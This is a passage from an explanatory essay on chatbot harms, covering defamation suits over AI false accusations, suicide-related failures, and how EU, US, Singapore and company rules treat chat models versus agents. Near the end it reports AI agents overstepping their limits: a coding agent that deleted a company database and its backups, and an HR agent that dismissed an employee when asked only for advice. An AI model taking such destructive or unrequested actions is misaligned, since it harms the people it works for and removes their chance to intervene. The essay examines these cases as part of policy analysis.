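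A warning on the screen would have been the simplest response. Habib's father believes his son would not have used ChatGPT if he had known of the risk, and a warning in 2023 might have made the parents ask about it. By late March, a standard message with a helpline number would have had to counteract months of conversation. OpenAI says in its defence in *Raine* that ChatGPT told Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If so, those messages did not prevent his death, which is a reason to doubt that a standard message would have been enough for Habib.

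An alert to Habib's parents would probably have helped more, because they could have talked to him, stayed with him and found a doctor. But parental controls work only if parents turn them on, and his family thought he was safe.

Handing the conversation to a trained person could have met the first two conditions, and perhaps the third, but doing this for every user at risk would take a large staff. By the October 2025 estimate, 1.2 million people had conversations that showed possible suicidal planning. Spending 15 minutes a week on each of them would take 300,000 hours a week, or 7,500 full-time staff. Many of the alerts would be false, and some users would stop confiding in ChatGPT if they knew a stranger might read their messages. A company could start with the clearest cases, such as a child who asks whether to kill himself.

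Even then, someone in an office abroad would have needed to find a boy in Lebanon and either persuade him, in a language he spoke, to accept help or contact people near him who could. There was still time to try this in late March, though nobody can say whether it would have saved him.

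## Court cases over false accusations

In most of the cases over deaths and delusions, the person harmed was the chatbot's user, but a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime may never have used it. Readers of the accusation usually don't know it is false, and the accused, who could correct it, doesn't know anyone has read it.

Defamation law deals with accusations like these. Claimants generally have to show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement harmed them. The details vary by country and American state, and some states presume harm when the accusation is serious enough.

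Public figures in the United States also have to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. When the defendant is a company, the claimant has to show that the people responsible for the statement had that state of mind, which is difficult if a language model wrote it and no employee saw it. The obvious way to prove knowledge is to tell the company about the error and see whether the statements continue, so most of these lawsuits depend on what happened after a complaint.

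### Why a generator is harder to correct than an article

If an online newspaper article contains a false accusation, the editor can rewrite it and put a correction at the top, and anyone who follows an old link will see the new version. Readers who never come back will miss the correction, but they will all have read the same text.

A chat model writes a new answer each time someone asks a question. If 2% of its answers about a person include a false accusation, and that person asks ten times to check, there is an 82% chance (0.98^10) that none of the ten answers will include it. But about 20 of every 1,000 other people who ask will read the accusation. If the company blocks one version, the accusation may return in different words.

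There is also no public record of who read a chatbot's false accusation. The company may have a record, because many chatbots store conversations. It could in principle search them and send a correction to everyone who received the accusation. No company in the cases below seems to have tried this.

### A reader who checked

*Walters v. OpenAI* concerned a false accusation that its only known reader, the journalist Frederick Riehl, caught. Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) reports that after several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary that falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl already knew about the lawsuit and had seen ChatGPT make mistakes before. He established within an hour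 and a half that the summary was wrong, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* lists her three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and his claim for damages failed. On the first reason, the think tank AEI notes that ChatGPT had told Riehl it couldn't open the link he had given it and had no information about the period in question.

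This case supports the view that readers can correct errors in text. Riehl noticed the error before he published anything, so nobody else needed to hear the correction. But he was a journalist with a professional reason to check the answer and a copy of the real complaint. An employer looking up Walters before offering him a job would probably have had neither. Cason asked what a reader in Riehl's position would have believed, so her ruling doesn't settle what would happen if a less careful reader believed a similar answer.

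### False statements after a complaint

James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in late May 2025 the summaries described him as serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. One cited Wikipedia as the source for the life sentence, although the Wikipedia article didn't mention it. Keene complained twice that month and again after 27 June, and says that Google privately apologised for an unknown error.

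More than a year later, on 15 June 2026, an AI Overview again described Keene as serving a life sentence, according to the amended complaint he filed that October. A July version called him a drug and gun dealer, a September version called him a drug "kingpin", and another included a weapons conspiracy in his record. Keene says he never sold guns, never faced a weapons charge and was never a kingpin.

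If Keene's dates are right, they show why blocking is difficult, since a filter for "life sentence" would have missed "kingpin". Google may also have fixed the first error and then brought it back with a later update to the model, which would have looked the same to Keene. Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case go ahead in September 2026. A day after Keene filed the amended complaint, Google had not yet answered it.

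The conservative activist Robby Starbuck first told Google in December 2023 that Bard, its chatbot at the time, was making false statements about him. His lawsuit concerns 22 statements dated from 14 August to 17 October 2025, after Google's legal department had received two letters from him. They include invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented shooting, and Google doesn't argue that any of the statements are true. The false claim that he took part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol appears four times in two weeks, while many of the others appear once or change in their details.

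On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Delaware requires only that a claim could possibly succeed, and at this stage she had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true, including that Google's AI had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 people. That number comes only from the AI itself, which may well have invented it too, since a language model doesn't normally have access to records of who received its answers. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) calls a chatbot's supposed admissions red herrings, but notes that continuing to publish false statements after a warning might count as actual malice.

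Starbuck also says that two people approached him in 2025 about things Google's AI had told them. Their accounts are better evidence than the AI's own figure, but he hasn't named them, and his lawyer told the court that identifying them could be a problem. Adams did not decide whether anyone except Starbuck received the 22 statements. If no one else did, they didn't harm his reputation, though they may still have distressed him. The case now moves to discovery, where each side must hand over evidence, so Google's records may show how many people read the statements.

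### The Munich ruling

A German court has gone further than any of the American ones. LG München I (2026), a judgment of the Munich regional court, concerns a publishing house and its subsidiary, which both say that AI Overviews confused them with unrelated companies. On 20 January 2026, a search for the publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced a summary that linked the publisher to fraud. A second search six days later produced new text with similar accusations.

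The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they completed. On 10 February a search still produced much the same accusations. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information. The summaries later changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

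German courts have usually treated search engines as indirectly liable for what they display, because they only help people find what others have written. *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the Munich court instead held Google directly liable. The judges reasoned that an AI Overview is Google's own statement, since it combines material from several pages into claims that may not appear on any of them. According to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026), the publishers would have nobody to sue if Google weren't responsible for such claims.

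The judgment of 28 May 2026 prohibits Google from repeating eight claims about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Because the order lists claims instead of exact sentences, Google can't comply just by changing the wording. But the order refers to the summaries shown in the case, so the parties could still argue about whether it covers a very different version.

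The injunction is temporary, and Google said in June that it planned to appeal. It said the case was about "specific and narrow errors". Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled in favour of a search engine on a similar question, on the grounds that users understand that an AI summary draws on other people's websites. That case involved trademarks and unfair competition, so the rulings don't directly conflict, but Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) concludes that German courts are still working out who is responsible for such summaries.

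### A solar company's lost contracts

None of these cases clearly establishes how much a false statement cost, though Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has tried to put a figure on its losses. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers explained that Google searches had led them to believe the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The government had never sued Wolf River.

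Wolf River alleges that a customer raised the accusations with the company in March 2025 and cancelled a $150,000 contract, even though Wolf River's chief executive explained that they were false. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes this allegation and considers Wolf River's case considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the company appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of financial losses.

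If the account is accurate, the correction reached the customer and still failed. The customer may not have believed the chief executive, who had an interest in denying the story, or may have believed the denial and still preferred a company with no such story. Someone choosing between several solar companies loses very little by avoiding one with a doubtful reputation, so the company can lose the contract over even a small remaining suspicion.

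Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. In June 2025 it estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. No court has tested either figure, and some of the customers might have cancelled anyway. In January 2026 a federal judge returned the case to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed a deadline for moving it to federal court.

### Whether to change the model or filter it

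Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer described him as a man who had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. The accusation was false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb took his case to Norway's data protection authority.

Holmen's case rests on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which also applies in Norway and requires companies to keep personal data accurate. This helps someone in his position because, unlike a defamation claim, noyb's *Complaint* (2025) doesn't have to show that anyone else read the answer. The complaint asks the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and adjust the model to give accurate results about him. It also asks for a temporary restriction on processing his data, and for OpenAI to notify everyone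 who received the output.

OpenAI replied that the case concerned an older version of ChatGPT, which it had since improved by adding web search, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. noyb accepts that ChatGPT has stopped calling Holmen a murderer, but argues that the false information may still be inside the model. In an earlier case about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI told noyb that it couldn't correct the data and could only block it in answers to certain prompts. noyb maintains in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that the law covers what a company stores as well as what it shows to users.

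The model probably never stored this accusation, since it is unlikely that any document in its training data called Holmen a murderer. It may have combined a few real details with the usual pattern of a crime news story, in which case there was no false record to delete. Even a model retrained from scratch could produce a similar false story. If unlearning worked reliably, removing a memorised fact from the model, such as someone's real address, would be much better than filtering it. For an invented story, it makes more sense to give the model accurate information or train it to state when it lacks information about a person.

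The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* says that attempts to reproduce the answer with ChatGPT and four other chatbots failed, and that Holmen's earlier prompts might have influenced the original answer. noyb says that the memory function was off and that other accounts could produce the false answer, but it has not published evidence of this. As the 2% example shows, a few failed attempts do not rule out an error that appears occasionally.

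The complaint was still pending in November 2026, according to noyb, and Ireland's data protection regulator is now handling it. European regulators have had little success against OpenAI so far. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reports that in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's regulator had imposed for several alleged violations. After a privacy investigation in Canada, OpenAI plans to explain more clearly how users can challenge the accuracy of ChatGPT's information, according to Dataconomy.

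### What each remedy restores

A retraction is meant to restore what readers believed before. It works best when it reaches the same people as the falsehood. A newspaper can roughly arrange this, but a chatbot company usually can't without searching its records. The later AI Overviews in the Munich case did something similar to a retraction for new readers. They also explained where the accusation came from by naming another company as the dubious one. The warehouse fire experiment suggests that this works better than deleting the accusation. But a customer who had read the January version and gone elsewhere had no reason to search again.

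Blocking a false accusation only reduces the number of future readers. If 100 people a year would otherwise read one about a solar company, a filter that catches 95% of cases would still let five see it, and any of them could be about to sign a $150,000 contract. Blocking every answer about a particular name would stop the accusation, but it would also hide accurate information about that person and everyone else with the same name.

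An injunction does not restore what the claimant has already lost, but it gives the company a reason to keep checking, since every repetition may bring a fine. The Munich publishers obtained an injunction about four months after the first search in the case. Keene says false statements about him continued for 17 months after he first complained. American courts are much more reluctant than German ones to prohibit statements before a trial, because of the First Amendment.

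Damages can pay for a loss but don't change what anybody believes. A court could compensate Wolf River fairly precisely for the $150,000 contract by working out the profit the company would have made. Other losses have no obvious price. Keene asks for at least $2.5 million in one part of the amended complaint and what appears to be $250 million in another, without explaining the difference. Starbuck is relying on emotional distress, including fear of an attack on his family. Adams held that this distress would be enough under Tennessee law, even without proof of damage to Starbuck's reputation.

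No American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot as of October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. Starbuck's earlier case against Meta ended when the company hired him, on undisclosed terms, to advise it on political bias in its chatbot.

A lawsuit can also spread the accusation. Perhaps nobody in Trondheim had seen ChatGPT's answer about Holmen before newspapers around the world printed it. The newspapers said it was false, which probably leaves him better off than if his neighbours had found the answer themselves. But Holmen worries about people who think "there is no smoke without fire", and publicity does little to reassure such people.

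### Disclaimers, prompts and monitoring

The companies' most common defence is that users know AI makes mistakes. In January 2026 Google argued in Keene's case that ordinary users wouldn't take AI Overviews as fact because they carry disclaimers, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). Similar warnings helped OpenAI defeat Walters. The judges in Keene's and Starbuck's cases would not decide the point until they had evidence of which warnings users had seen. The Munich judges rejected the argument and remarked that it implied Google's feature was largely untrustworthy.

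I think the disclaimers deserve little weight outside cases like Riehl's. "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every sentence in an answer, so it doesn't help a reader find the false one. Participants in the persuasion experiments were very poor at judging which claims were accurate. And a reader who takes the warning seriously may choose another solar company instead of spending an hour checking court records.

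Google's second defence is that the claimant provoked the false answer. Feiner's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reports that Google blamed "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations" in the Starbuck case. This is a good defence if it is true, because an answer that the claimant induced and nobody else saw has not damaged their reputation. It would not help Google much against Wolf River, which says that its customers found the accusations through ordinary searches. In the Munich case, the search included the word "scam", which makes an accusation more likely. But the publishers said, and Google didn't dispute, that Google's autocomplete suggested the search to anyone who typed the company's name.

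The strongest defence is that no company can have people check billions of answers in advance. A company that had to pay for every error might refuse to answer questions about people or businesses at all, and customers would then lose accurate warnings about companies that cheat them. Removing an answer whenever somebody complains would also lose accurate warnings, since dishonest companies would complain too. Google pointed out in Munich that customers had posted many negative reviews of the publisher.

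The Munich court's approach avoids most of this. According to Grünecker, the court suggested that Google may have to compare a summary with its source pages after a complaint, but didn't require Google to monitor everything. An employee or another language model can do this comparison fairly easily when the summary has links. It is harder when a chat model answers from its training alone, as ChatGPT apparently did with Holmen, because there is no source to check against. In that case the company could at least ask the model the same question a few hundred times in different wordings, to see how often the accusation appears and whether a fix has worked.

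### Whether money can make up for a lost reputation

Money can make up for much of the harm to a business. A solar company wants contracts for the money they bring in, so a payment is a fairly good substitute if it comes in time. If the company closes or lays off half its staff before the case ends, a later payment may compensate the owners, but it won't bring back the jobs.

A person is harder to compensate than a company. If people suspect a neighbour of killing his or her own children, money can't restore their trust. Some of the worst losses may also go unnoticed. An employer who reads a false accusation can reject an applicant without giving a reason, and the applicant will never know there was anything to correct or sue over. Wolf River found out only because customers who had already signed contracts had to explain why they were cancelling.

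Little is known about how long this kind of harm lasts. No study seems to have followed people or companies that a chatbot falsely accused and measured whether their reputations recovered. Research on corrections mostly measures what people believe, but the Wolf River customer's decision suggests that people can reject an accusation and still avoid the accused.

An experiment could test this cheaply. Researchers could show people AI summaries of several invented solar companies, one of them with a false report of a lawsuit. They could then correct the report for half of the participants and ask everyone which company they would hire. Asking again a month later would show whether the suspicion fades. If Wolf River's sales records become public at a trial, they could be even more informative, because they would show whether customers came back after the false summaries stopped.

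## How laws and company rules separate chatbots from agents

Judges usually see a conversation only after someone has been harmed. Legislators and companies write their rules in advance, so they have to choose what brings a system under a rule, such as the type of product, the model's capabilities, the subject of the text, its effect on people or the tools the system can use. This choice determines which harms the rule can prevent. For example, a rule that covers only systems with tools would not apply to a chat model that draws up a dangerous schedule for stopping an epilepsy medicine, though a rule about harm to users might.

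### The EU's ban on manipulation

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It also bans systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. Neither ban is limited to systems that use tools, so a text-only system can break both. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

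The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, include several examples that involve only conversation. Among them are a chatbot that encourages users to kill themselves, a companion app that makes users so emotionally dependent that some may become suicidal, and a well-being chatbot that pushes people to exercise without rest or water until one of them has a heart attack. The prohibition applies even if the company did not intend the harm, provided the harm was reasonably likely and the company did not take suitable steps to prevent it.

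The guidelines list "duration and reversibility" among the factors for deciding whether a harm is significant, along with severity, the number of people affected and their vulnerability. Long-lasting or irreversible harm typically counts as significant, while brief and reversible effects may not, unless they happen often. The guidelines also note that psychological harm can build up unnoticed, which fits the reports of delusions that grew over months of conversation.

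The ban mostly does not cover ordinary mistakes. A system that makes something up by accident may not count as deceptive, particularly if the company has warned users about its limits, built in safeguards, and did not intend or deploy the system for sensitive fields such as health. It is unclear whether this exception applies when a chat model wrongly tells a man on warfarin that he can take ibuprofen. The company may never have marketed the model as a medical product, but people ask it medical questions every day.

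The Article 5 ban also applies only if the system distorts someone's decision. A person who asks for instructions to make a pathogen and receives accurate ones has made their own decision, so the ban doesn't cover the exchange, even if many people later die.

*Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

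### Models and agents under the AI Act

A different part of the Act covers dangerous instructions. It places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and stricter duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10^25 calculations. Companies whose models pose this risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, names four risks to assess in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. A model can contribute to weapons or manipulation through text alone.

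Access to tools is one of several factors under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether the Commission designates it as a systemic risk. The Act has no separate category for agents. An agent normally contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, so the rules for models and for AI systems both apply to it.

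Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system might not cover what agents do autonomously (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). In April 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, replied to such concerns in general terms, saying that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI and that the Commission was still assessing the new risks (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*).

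Parliament and the EU's governments amended the Act in July 2026 without creating a category for agents. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mentions "Agentic AI" in an annex, in a list of codes for the organisations that check high-risk systems. The term falls under the code for emerging technologies that no other code covers.

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk status depends mainly on what a system is for. A system that ranks job applicants is on the high-risk list even if it only writes a sentence about each one for a manager to read. Before the Commission adds a new use to the list, Article 7 requires it to consider how easily people can correct or reverse the system's results. The article doesn't allow harm to health, safety or fundamental rights to be treated as easily reversible, and it makes no exception for systems that only write text.

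The Act's duties begin on different dates, some of which the amendment postponed:

- **February 2025:** the bans on manipulation and exploitation began to apply.
- **August 2025:** the duties on providers of general-purpose models began.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission's AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the Act, and chatbots had to start telling users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).
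- **2 December 2026:** new bans began to apply to systems that create sexual images, video or audio of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. This was also the deadline for older systems to start marking the text, images and other content they generate as artificial.
- **2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028:** the high-risk rules begin, first for listed uses such as recruitment and then for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

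The rule about notifying users applies equally to chatbots and agents. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* points out that an agent that communicates only with other machines does not have to give the notice, because there is nobody to inform. Other duties may still apply to it.

### Chatbot laws in American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The full definition, which the law firm ZwillGen quotes, does not depend on whether the system has tools.

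The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it may well include general products such as ChatGPT, even though most people use them for other things. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, it excludes stand-alone voice assistants, some video game characters, and chatbots that companies use only for customer service.

The main requirement of *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (AGORA, 2025) is that nobody may operate a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis line if they express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish details of it. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must also make clear that it is AI. When operators know that a user is a child, they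 must remind the user every three hours to take a break.

People injured because an operator broke the law can sue. Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* explains that they can claim the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and can ask a court to order the operator to comply. A plaintiff would still have to show that the violation caused the injury, which is the hardest part of the existing cases over deaths.

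New York's law took effect in November 2025, slightly before California's. It also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. Its definition of a companion is a little narrower because it refers to features such as remembering earlier conversations and asking personal questions unprompted. California's law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, focuses more on foreseeable emotional use. A company could bring a chat model closer to New York's definition by adding a memory feature, even if the model's answers stayed much the same.

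Steve Padilla, the California senator behind SB 243, proposed another bill about chatbots, children and sexually explicit material. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* lists a behavioural health association among its supporters and the industry group TechNet among its opponents. Illinois restricted a subject instead. Its August 2025 law prohibits anyone from offering therapy through AI, whatever the product is called, unless a licensed professional is responsible for it.

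California also has a law about the most powerful models, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Under the law, a model could do this by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, and it can give that help through text alone. But the law excludes information publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form. It is unclear how this exclusion would apply to a model that picks the most promising of two hundred published methods.

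Laws that regulate what a chatbot writes may also face a constitutional challenge, because the judge in *Garcia* left open whether a language model's output is protected speech.

### Reversibility in guidance for agents

Singapore's guidance is the clearest example of a rule built around what agents can do. The government launched it at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 and described it as the first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)). Companies face no penalty for ignoring its recommendations.

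Companies should first assess how risky it is to use an agent for a given task. According to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, the relevant factors include how much error the field can tolerate, how complex the task is, whether the agent can reach sensitive data, and whether its actions are reversible. Changes that may cause concern include updating a customer database and making a payment. Companies should then limit the agent to the tools and data it needs.

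The framework also recommends checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's next action, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*. For example, a company might let an agent look up a customer's order freely but require approval before it issues a refund. The framework would not apply if a chat model drafted a message promising the refund and an employee sent it, even though the customer would still have been promised the refund.

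Other governments have started to write rules for agents. Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) lists rules from China's internet regulator among developments in mid-2026.

### Capability thresholds at AI companies

The leading AI companies have frameworks that tie safeguards to what a model can do. They test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. If a model reaches a set threshold, the company has to add protections before releasing it, or release it only to certain people.

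Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts that someone would need to develop a new one. Neither threshold depends on whether the model has tools. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and acknowledged some uncertainty. The Active Site trial tried to measure something close to CB-1.

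The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar pair of thresholds. "High" means a model could help people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats, and "Critical" means it could help experts create new ones. That summer, OpenAI applied its "High" safeguards to ChatGPT's agent and then to GPT-5, which people mostly used for ordinary chat.

The same framework uses irreversibility to choose which risks to track this way. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself met these criteria. OpenAI also tracked persuasion until 2025, when it dropped that category. It now addresses persuasion through its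 usage policies and investigations of misuse.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would likely result. The opinion shifts in the persuasion experiments would meet this threshold only if somebody could use the same ability to do damage on a very large scale.

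Anthropic's summary of its threshold tests in the September system card covers weapons, automated AI research and the risk of a model acting against its developers' wishes, but doesn't mention a threshold for persuasion. The company's standard safety evaluations separately test how a model treats users' well-being.

These thresholds are designed for disasters, so they have little to do with a single death after months of conversation. Companies handle that risk through model training and features such as parental controls. The weapons thresholds apply fully to systems that only produce text.

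### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released a single model under two names, an example of how a threshold works in practice. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, so anyone can use it. Organisations doing useful work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which costs the same.

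The safeguards depend on the subject of a request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, they block the model or limit its performance in risky areas. A student who asks Fable how to modify a virus may therefore get no answer, while a scientist at an approved laboratory could ask Mythos the same question and get a full reply. Connecting the model to a calendar would not change the danger in either case.

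Outside the restricted areas, the two versions perform almost identically. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. The safeguards affect some researchers more than these averages suggest, and a virologist who can't get approval may find Fable nearly useless for work unrelated to weapons.

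The company has loosened these limits when they blocked too much. In August 2026 it changed an earlier version, Fable 5, to block about 85% fewer biology requests, while continuing to bar risky work in virology and toxicology (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

Anthropic still does some monitoring of approved Mythos users. By default, it keeps their data for 30 days to check for misuse. This may help the company notice a dangerous exchange within a few weeks and close the account.

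### Confirmation before an action

For agents, companies add protections based on the action rather than the subject. OpenAI trained Operator, the browser agent it launched in January 2025, to ask the user before completing a purchase or sending an email. Anthropic's browser extension for Claude, released that August, asks before it buys or publishes anything or shares personal data. ChatGPT Work lets the user choose whether it asks first.

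Suppose an agent is about to pay a £300 deposit on a holiday cottage. The software running the agent holds the payment and shows the user the amount and the recipient. The payment goes through only if the user agrees, so the user has the same chance to notice a mistake as someone reading a chatbot's suggestion. For that one step, confirmation gives the agent the same delay between output and effect that a text-only system always has.

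A similar confirmation step would do little for a chat model, because the effect often begins when the user reads the answer. Asking "Do you want to see this advice about your medicine?" would not help the user judge whether the advice was right. Confirmation also would not prevent deliberate misuse, since a person who wants instructions for a weapon would agree.

### The rules side by side

| Instrument | What triggers it | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
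|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | Do not sell or use the system | In force since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | The model's capabilities, including tool use | Test the model and reduce risks | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high risk | The system's intended use | Manage risks and ensure human oversight | Begins December 2027 |
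| California SB 243 | Ability to meet social needs | Suicide protocol and AI notice | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's companion law | Features that simulate a relationship | Suicide protocol and regular reminders | In force since November 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Size of the model and its developer | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks | In force since January 2026 |
| Singapore's framework | Use of agents, with reversibility as a risk factor | Limit tools and set approval points | Voluntary, since January 2026 |
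| Anthropic's thresholds | Ability to help make weapons | Block risky subjects or vet users | Applied to Fable and Mythos |
| OpenAI's framework | Capability for severe harm that is instantaneous or irremediable | Add safeguards before release | Version of April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Dangerous capability, including manipulation | Add safeguards at the threshold | Version of September 2025 |
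| Companies' confirmation rules | A consequential tool call | Ask the user first | Vary by product |

### Harms that fall between the rules

Most of these instruments treat text as capable of causing harm. The EU's ban applies to a chatbot's effects on people, the two companion laws to its relationship with the user, and the capability thresholds to what someone could do with its answers. The view that text can be corrected but actions can't has most influenced the rules written specifically for agents, where reversibility determines when a person must approve a step. OpenAI's framework and the Commission's guidelines also use reversibility, but apply it to the harm itself, whether text or an action causes it.

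Dangerous biological instructions and conversations about suicide have received the most attention, but the biggest gap in the rules is ordinary wrong answers. If a general chat model gives the man on warfarin bad advice, capability thresholds don't apply, because they are meant for catastrophes and not for one person's bleeding. The companion laws don't apply either, since he hasn't mentioned suicide. The EU's ban probably doesn't cover an accidental error, and the rule that agents must get confirmation before acting doesn't apply because the model only gives advice.

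He or his family could still sue, but only after he has been hurt. A new EU directive on product liability covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it allows claims for physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. Under the directive, information is not itself a product, so courts may have to decide whether a false sentence is a defect in the software or only bad information.

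These laws partly cover delusions. A chatbot that spends months persuading someone that their neighbours are spying on them might break the EU's ban, if an authority could show that the chatbot manipulated the person into a harmful decision. But the suicide protocols in California and New York would not start until the person expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

Defamation and data protection law, which existed long before chatbots, mainly cover false accusations. None of these laws or company rules deals directly with a mistake that passes from one program to another, such as an invented package name in an instruction file. The chat model that writes the name makes no tool call, so there is no action for the user to approve. The agent that later installs the package may ask for approval, but the user would see only a plausible name and have little reason to refuse.

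## Where an oversight line could be drawn

Rules written for agents don't protect someone who follows a chat model's bad advice about warfarin. They may still be good rules, because some of the reasons for watching agents closely hold even if text can also cause harm.

### The case for stricter rules on agents

When an agent makes a tool call, the harness usually carries it out within seconds, so a person can only stop it beforehand. The founder of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, says a coding agent deleted the company's main database and the backups stored with it in a single call. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. A person following a chat model's instructions could have typed the same command, but would have had time to reconsider before running it.

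Agents can also turn a misunderstanding straight into an action. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite an example from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems. A manager asks an HR agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee. A chat model that misread the request in the same way would write a dismissal letter, which the manager could throw away.

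*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described a permanent total or partial loss, 29% a recovery that took a lot of work, and 31% an easy recovery. People are more likely to report a disaster than a nuisance, so these percentages don't apply to agents' mistakes in general.

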